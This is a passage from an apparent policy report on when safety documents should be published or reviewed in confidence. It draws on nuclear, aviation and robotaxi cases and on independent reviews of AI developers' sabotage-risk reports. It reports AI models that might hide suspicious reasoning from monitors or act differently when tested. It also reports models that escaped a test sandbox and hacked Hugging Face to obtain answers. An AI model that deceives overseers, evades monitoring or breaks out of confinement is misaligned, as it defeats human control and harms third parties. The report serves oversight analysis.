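At Indian Point, the NRC examined Entergy's analysis, but did so poorly. It failed the fourth condition when it described a one-minute calculation as a one-hour test. The third condition fails whenever a danger crosses a border. For example, a frontier AI model built in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, but Kenyans don't elect California's legislature.

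Even where representation fails, people do not need the full documents. Most neighbours would want to know how large the danger is, who has checked the company's work, what the reviewers doubted and what to do in an emergency. Harckham asked for much more, including Entergy's supporting expert reports. Such a request is easier to justify after a regulator has misreported its own work, because residents then have less reason to rely on its summary.

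### Other companies can learn from a published procedure

The simplest argument for making procedures public is that companies can learn from each other. They face similar dangers, and some handle them better than others, but the rest can adopt a better method only if they know about it.

A recent study of AI companies provides evidence that published documents contain methods worth copying. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frontier AI frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The best framework scored 35%, but SaferAI calculated that a company could score 52% by combining the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. If the frameworks had been secret, SaferAI could not have made this calculation and companies could not have acted on it.

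Learning about mistakes matters as much, because once somebody has described a fault in a shared tool, the whole industry can check for it. The Indian Point scientist told investigators that he typically used the same wrong constant when he assessed other nuclear plants. The expert team also searched other plants' safety reports and found that one operating plant, Dresden in Illinois, and several applicants for new licences had used ALOHA for gas pipelines. The team found no problem in those cases because the pipelines were much smaller or farther away.

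Companies can share lessons without telling the public, as American nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. That may be enough where every company belongs to the same organization. But AI has many newcomers, foreign companies and university researchers, who would learn nothing from lessons shared only among members.

Copying also spreads bad methods, as it did with the walruses in the oil companies' spill plans. Publication at least lets readers notice that several plans are almost identical, which a regulator reading them one at a time may overlook.

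### Will companies write vaguely if they have to publish?

Critics of publication argue that it changes the document itself:

1. Readers can embarrass or sue a company for breaking a specific promise, but hardly for breaking a vague one.
2. A company that has to publish will therefore replace numbers and deadlines with phrases such as "appropriate measures".
3. The regulator, the staff and the public all end up with a less useful document.

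This resembles the candour argument, but it concerns promises rather than admissions. It also counts against the discipline argument, because the more effectively outsiders can punish a broken promise, the more reason a company's lawyers have to avoid making one.

The published AI frameworks fit this prediction. SaferAI's scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and it found that almost no company had quantified how much risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on what each provision of the April 2025 version requires, encourages or merely allows. Coggins and colleagues also point out that the framework lets the company's chief executive decide to release systems with dangerous capabilities.

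Neither study shows that publication caused the vagueness. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the published frameworks with confidential ones that the same companies wrote for a regulator. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study had published their frameworks, yet the best scored more than four times as high as the worst, so something other than publication must explain much of the difference. Some companies may have had nothing specific to say, because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks. Most of the frameworks also began as voluntary commitments, which no regulator could send back for revision. And the graders chose the criteria, so a company that manages risk well in an unusual way could score badly.

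A vague plan is harder for outsiders to test than a specific one that contains mistakes. Readers could show that telephone numbers in BP's spill plan were wrong, but nobody can disprove a promise to respond "promptly".

A legislature can limit vagueness by specifying what a published document must contain. It could require the company to name the test it uses, the result that would stop a release, the job title of whoever decides, and the deadline for reporting an incident. These requirements would make it difficult for a company to promise only "appropriate measures", though its answers could still be poor.

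### A public summary beside a confidential full version

The other common solution is for the company to give the regulator a full, specific version in confidence and publish a summary for everybody else. In principle the summary gives the public an explanation, but only if it agrees with the full version.

Suppose the frozen-pea factory promises monthly tests of its gas detectors in a published summary, but its confidential procedure reads "monthly, except during the harvest", when the factory is busiest. An inspector who reads only the full procedure sees that the staff are following it, while a neighbour who reads only the summary believes the detectors work all summer. Neither can discover the discrepancy alone, and each may assume that the other is checking the factory's claims.

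Something similar happened unintentionally at Indian Point, where the people who approved a pipeline had read a more cautious analysis than the one the NRC's scientist carried out. He wrote a six-page review, which an inspector cut to four pages and the agency then put in a public inspection report. The report described flying debris as part of what he had analysed, although he had written only that it "may also accompany" an explosion and had not calculated its effects. FERC's order approving the pipeline stated that the NRC had given no credit for the pipe's extra protection, although one of the scientist's key calculations had taken 65% credit for it.

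When only a summary is published, the public cannot rely on it, because the company or agency may be following different procedures. The regulator also loses the help of outside critics, who have been looking for faults in the summary rather than the full text. The summary can even do harm if it persuades a qualified critic that there is nothing left to investigate.

Redaction avoids much of this problem, because the remaining words are the same as in the full version and brackets or black bars show where something is missing. A separately written summary has no such marks. A company that prefers a summary could attach a table showing which section of the full version supports each public claim, and the regulator could have a reader compare the two documents before publication. The reader might need a day to check a ten-page summary and would have to repeat the check whenever the company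 revised either document.

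## What makes closed review sufficient

The engineer who challenged the pipeline analysis at Indian Point could do so only because he had obtained part of it. When nobody outside can read a document, the reviewer has to find the mistakes alone, so a closed review must meet a higher standard than an open one. The public has good reason to trust a review it cannot see if six conditions hold:

1. The reviewer sees everything relevant, including what the company did not offer.
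2. The reviewer is competent to judge it.
3. The reviewer is independent, so its income, career and future access do not depend on pleasing the company.
4. Somebody can refuse permission because of what the reviewer finds.
5. The reviewer leaves reasons that others can examine later.
6. The reviewer looks again after changes and incidents.

### Why these conditions matter

No reviewer can read every file in a company, so the quality of their access depends mainly on who chooses the files. A reviewer who can ask for any document, question any employee and test the product can follow up on doubts. If the company chooses the files, even an excellent reviewer can assess only what the company provides.

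The American meat inspectors had the plants' plans but lacked the competence to judge them. Competence often conflicts with independence, because the people who understand a new machine best tend to work for its maker. A regulator may need their help, but someone with no stake in the outcome should make the decision.

Someone must be able to refuse approval, but it need not be the reviewer. A university laboratory can test a crane's brakes and send the results to a regulator that can ban the crane. If nobody can ban it, the company can ignore the results and keep using the crane. People tell less to those who can punish them, which is why NASA, not the FAA, collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes. That is a good reason to have a separate reporting channel, but it doesn't justify leaving nobody with the power to refuse approval.

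Written reasons are useful even if they stay sealed for years. The NRC's Inspector General could work out what had gone wrong at Indian Point because a scientist's calculations still existed. Reviews go out of date, sometimes within weeks if the product is software.

The public can check several of these conditions without reading the confidential documents. A regulator can announce who the reviewer was, who paid for the review, what powers the reviewer had and when the last review took place. The reviewer's access to information is the hardest condition to check, because even the reviewer may not know what the company left out.

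### What the FAA did not know about the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows. These employees know the aircraft better than a visiting official could, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them. An FAA office with just over 40 staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees, whose salaries Boeing still paid. According to the House transport committee's 2020 report, 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 perceived undue pressure.

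Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

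Boeing also held back a test result. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House committee found that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

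An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated the MCAS software as a complete function. It also found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently. The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification, but officials who didn't know there was a problem had little reason to use it.

After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to stop unwanted tail movements. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months later. The public did not see the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019. The FAA was right to look again, but airlines and passengers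 could not object to a risk they had not heard about.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to postpone a criminal prosecution. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. By then Congress had required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and had given the agency more control over which of their employees could act on its behalf.

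### The documents behind the MAX's return to service

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA's second review was much stronger than its first. Experts from NASA and the US Air Force joined a board that checked the work, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil made their own assessments. The FAA published a long summary of its findings and invited comments on the changes it planned to require. The new software compared readings from two sensors and would normally activate only once each time the aircraft's angle became too steep.

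The FAA did not publish the engineering documents. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested them in 2019 so that independent experts could check the fix, and the agency released them with heavy redactions. The group sued, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency in Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA.

The group's experts argued that they could not judge the fix from the unredacted text. The group also said that promising Boeing secrecy was inconsistent with the FAA head's public promise of a transparent process. The FAA and Boeing had made serious mistakes the last time they examined the aircraft in private.

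The FAA and Boeing replied that the documents contained technical data and methods of showing compliance that had cost Boeing money to develop. They said competitors could use the documents to get their own aircraft certified more cheaply, and that Boeing had always kept them private. The court accepted this and held that general statements about transparency did not cancel the FAA's assurances of confidentiality to Boeing.

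The court was probably right on the law, because Exemption 4 does not weigh how much the public would gain from reading a document. But the ruling did not resolve the experts' practical complaint. In a nuclear licensing case, they might have been allowed to read the documents under a protective order. The Freedom of Information Act has no equivalent, because an agency that releases a document to one requester must in effect release it to everyone, including Airbus.

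The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is a fairly good example of closed review. The European regulator did not rely on the FAA's conclusion and could have kept the plane grounded in Europe. It approved the plane two months after the FAA did and got Boeing to agree to further work on the sensor system. Although passengers could not read the documents themselves, they could see that several authorities with the power to refuse approval had done so.

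### What Cruise showed the regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but ran over her, then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. The California DMV said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

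Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024. It found that staff had planned to rely on the video to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted or blurred it in some meetings. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find enough evidence that anyone had set out to deceive them.

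In November 2024 Cruise admitted to worse conduct than the law firm had found. It said it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The federal road safety regulator had already fined it $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging, and California's utilities regulator had imposed a $112,500 penalty.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension had a far greater effect on Cruise, which stopped its driverless service nationwide within days. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

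The DMV had the power to refuse and used it 11 days after receiving the full video. But its access to evidence was weak because it had relied on Cruise to present the evidence against the company. The meeting also left no reliable record, so the DMV and Cruise could later disagree about what had been shown on screen. A rule requiring companies to hand over the complete file before such a meeting would have prevented that disagreement, even if the public never saw the file.

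### Reading an AI company's unredacted report

Some AI developers now let an independent reviewer read a confidential document and publish an opinion of it. In an early example, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that an AI model secretly works against its developer, for instance by hiding a flaw in the code it writes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

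METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of work by a small team. The team read the report with and without its redactions, along with an internal review by Anthropic staff and some samples of test data. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities.

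Anthropic looks for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning its model writes out before acting. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down and still behave badly. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader with only the original text could not have made that correction.

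METR could tell the public that the redactions were fairly small and that the stated reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercial information, were accurate. It could also say that the redactions affecting its own conclusions concerned how much computing had gone into one model and how two models differed. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list or directly verify the computing estimates, and it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. Anthropic read the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement but made no changes.

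Anthropic chose the reviewer, METR, but apparently did not pay for the review. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free credit to use them. It also has other funding, and reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

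A reviewer that needs no fee still depends on companies to let it in again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of a pilot with several AI companies, describes how the need for good relations affected its work. It influenced the design of the process, which gave companies a "silent exit option", and made METR slower to contest redactions. Few reviewers admit this, and METR deserves credit for doing so. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have this problem.

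### Later reviews and heavier redactions

METR has tended to accept Anthropic's overall conclusions while disputing the evidence for them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it objected that the main evidence for limits on what the model could do alone was a survey of 16 employees. It also worried that the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

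Two months later METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

In both reviews, METR gave weight to what had happened since the model's release. This is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but it cannot help decide whether to release the next one. METR also could not have stopped a release.

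In March, METR published two reviews of an Anthropic document, one of the version it originally received and one of the version Anthropic revised after METR's comments (METR 2026). This record is useful because anyone can compare the reviews and see that two significant objections and six minor ones in the first are absent from the second. The terms were less reassuring, because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication. It did not, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

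By November 2026 outsiders had much less to examine. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

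Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

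His safety argument for secrecy is stronger than the usual claim that disclosure might save a rival money, because here the rival's progress is part of the risk. But withholding the evidence still leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. An agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute could read the hidden evidence and say whether it agreed with METR, without helping any competitor.

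The same project shows what a reviewer can add when a public document differs from its private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

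### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch staff make decisions and ask to see things that no report mentions, so these promises address the limited access that allowed the FAA and the DMV to be misled.

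Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but if its report is favourable, it will be hard to tell whether it softened its findings to protect the business relationship.

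METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (its internal design).

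Anthropic gave up its veto over the evaluator METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the hidden text. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, study a limited subject and need the company's approval to publish. The public therefore needs to know an evaluator's tier to judge how much a favourable report is worth.

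OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources its assessment needs, whereas an employee can look around more freely.

An unusual provision in Apollo's agreement prevents it from publishing what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or gossip, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to report a concern that only one frightened employee is willing to describe. OpenAI may also request redactions, but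 not just because a finding is unfavourable.

### When two reviewers miss the same thing

OpenAI and Anthropic each have several evaluators, which seems safer than having one. How much safer depends on whether they overlook the same faults. The number that gets past two reviewers is:

Faults missed by both = faults missed by the first × the share of those that the second also misses

In an invented example, a company's safety documents contain 100 serious faults and the first reviewer finds 80. The table shows what different second reviewers would add.

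| Second reviewer | Faults found working alone | New faults found among the 20 missed | Faults still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Equally good, with unrelated blind spots | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Equally good, with the same training and tools | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Less able, with unrelated blind spots | 50 | 10 | 10 |

With these figures, the similar expert finds 80 faults, but only two are new because the first reviewer has already found the other 78. The less able reviewer finds ten new ones. A company could truthfully announce that two leading experts had each found 80% of the faults, even though together they had missed 18%.

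The NRC and the industry's peer reviewers both missed the same corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor. Boeing employees acting for the FAA were supposed to check the company, but they worked in the same organisation and under the same pressures as the designers.

AI evaluators have the additional problem that much of their evidence comes from the developer. If the company's training records leave something out, four organisations can read the same records and all miss it. OpenAI has given its evaluators different subjects, which covers more topics but may mean that only one evaluator examines each question closely.

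AI reviewers can also miss problems. Anthropic used AI to scan its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. In its March review, METR advised using several different models for important checks like this, ideally with people verifying the results, so that anything one model missed would be more likely to be caught.

A regulator can estimate how much two reviewers' findings overlap by planting known errors in a test document and comparing which ones each reviewer finds. In a related test of safeguards rather than documents, METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and discovered several new weaknesses. In October 2026, a METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Attacking the system is useful because the tester does not have to start from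 the company's description of it.

### Who can refuse?

Embedded evaluators can criticise an AI company, but none of their agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI appears to let them stop a model's release. Some legislators want to write that power into law. Illinois has moved towards compulsory audits, and in Britain the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for a regulator with much stronger powers.

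The committee questioned AI companies about compulsory independent testing at a hearing on 13 October 2026. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, had written to them beforehand that Britain's rules were "not yet fit for the future", as LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports. The committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the following month.

Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But the committee found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it. Independent evaluators had no guaranteed access. The government's AI Security Institute had the expertise to test models but depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

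The committee recommended a new regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to require independent verification of developers' safety claims. The regulator could also pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. Ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. This would separate the people who need companies' cooperation from those who may have to punish the companies.

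Separating the institute's testers from the officials who can refuse approval creates a risk that the 737 MAX case showed clearly. The testers' knowledge would be useless if it never reached those officials. Independent verification could also become a formality if developers choose and pay the verifiers. A regulator could reduce this second risk by assigning the verifiers itself and charging the developer a fee.

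The government has so far proposed something milder. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to assess how well AI companies manage risks, and offered them the institute's help. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists this among four safeguards he wants countries to agree on by November 2027. The list does not include a regulator that can block a release, so an expert who found a serious danger might still have to persuade the company to act.

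## What frontier AI laws require developers to publish and to file in confidence

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let in the evaluators now working there, but frontier AI laws require developers to publish some documents and to file others with an authority that keeps them confidential. California passed the first such law in the United States, and New York and Illinois have adapted it. The European Union has its own system, in which the authority sees much more than its American counterparts do.

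### What California makes public

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write a frontier AI framework, post it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

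One of the ten subjects in the framework is how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The public therefore gets at least an outline of the incident plan, but it may get no more, because the developer only has to describe its approach. A hospital that relies on the model could read the whole framework without learning whom to call or how soon to expect a warning.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

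No official has to approve the framework, but a developer that departs from it breaks the law. The framework therefore works like a licence condition, although the developer needs no licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the penalty can reach $1 million per violation and that only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The risk of a penalty gives companies another reason to write vaguely, and the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

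### What California receives in confidence

The confidential filings go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Every three months, large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells Cal OES in writing.

Internal use matters because a company's staff may work with its most capable model before anyone else can. But the duty covers only a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that does no assessment has nothing to file. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies may skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if completing one triggers a filing. Coglianese and Lazer described the same incentive in their example of a company deciding whether to pay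 for a study of its own plant. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses these risks and to follow that description.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The next section of the law, as published by the legal research site CounselStack, requires a report to include the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The frozen-pea factory could have met that standard without mentioning the two most useful facts in its incident report, the worn valve label and the absent receptionist.

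SB 53 exempts these filings completely from California's public records law, so Cal OES can withhold a whole report even if nothing in it would help a rival or an attacker. In the Waymo case, by contrast, the Department of Motor Vehicles had to consider which passages of an application were secret.

The law also restricts who in government can read the filings. Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law's list of what they may share omits the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security threats, and the federal government is better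 equipped to handle those threats.

From 2027, Cal OES must write an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The public therefore won't learn which models pose a threat, as Johnson (2025) pointed out before the law took effect. There are so few developers, though, that if two reported incidents in a year, readers could probably guess which ones, unless Cal OES removed so much detail that other developers learned nothing from the report.

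California may not always receive the reports. Cal OES can designate a federal rule or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, even if the document doesn't require reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow that document then complies with this part of the state law.

### Can the state read behind the redactions?

A developer may redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Companies commonly use trade secrecy to avoid sharing information about their models, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site.

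Neither the section on publication nor the one on reporting gives Cal OES a right to read the text that developers must keep, though the duty to keep it would be pointless if nobody could ever ask for it. Cal OES also has no express duty to check the justifications. The law requires it to review developers' incident reports, but not their frameworks.

The Attorney General has a stronger way to obtain the unredacted framework. California's Government Code lets heads of state departments subpoena documents when they investigate possible violations of laws they are responsible for, and the Attorney General regularly uses this power against companies. If the state sues, it can also demand relevant documents from the company. A court could then order the company to hand over the unredacted framework, probably under a protective order. SB 53 also gives whistleblowers some protection, so an employee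 who knows that a redaction hides a serious weakness can report it.

These routes mostly work once somebody suspects a violation, which is hard to do from a heavily redacted document. The American nuclear regulator reads the whole document before deciding what to withhold from the public. In California the company decides what to redact, and the state may find out years later whether the redactions were justified. After five years, the company may have deleted the redacted text.

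### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first tried to give the state more access. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it passed in June 2025 would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security agency read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended text largely follows California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

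The amended act still differs from SB 53. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, who must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor can compare the framework with what the company's staff actually do. The value of the audits will depend on the same conditions as any closed review, especially whether the auditor can see everything relevant and is free to displease the company.

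### What the European Commission receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, their unredacted safety framework within five business days of finalising it. They must also file a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, so it resembles a safety case. Companies may redact the report only where national security laws require it. A company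 acting in good faith can file the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first.

A company can start selling a model before the AI Office has accepted its report. The Office can read the report's reasoning on the day of release and conclude a month later that it is poor, when millions of people may already be using the model.

The public is entitled to see less of these documents in the EU than in California. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce severe risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. But the same large developers also publish frameworks for California. If a company uses one framework for both places, EU officials can compare the public version with the full one to check whether the redactions are fair, though neither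 system requires them to.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may ask only for what they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but it may leave a later investigator unable to see what the regulator read. Anyone can still request documents under the EU's general law on public access, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless disclosure serves an overriding public interest. American federal law has no such balancing test for commercial information.

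Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can order a developer to supply documents, but must state its legal basis and purpose. It can also test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The act does not require the Commission to announce its requests for documents, so outsiders may not know when it has made one.

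The table leaves out Illinois, whose law matters here mainly for its audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | The framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce severe risks |
| What the authority receives | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports, among other filings | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
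| What the developer may redact | Published text, for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons | Published text, on similar grounds | Published summaries, to protect safeguards and commercial information, but almost nothing in the filed versions |
| Who accepts or rejects the document | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody beforehand, though the Commission can order changes later |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
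| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. A $1 million fine would be a minor expense for the same company, though the bad publicity might do significant harm.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

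In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its AI models could hack. It switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena tested the attack against each kind. Three of the four require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. Only the fourth could apply. It has three elements:

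1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first element was uncertain in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Lawyers could also argue about whether software can deceive anyone.

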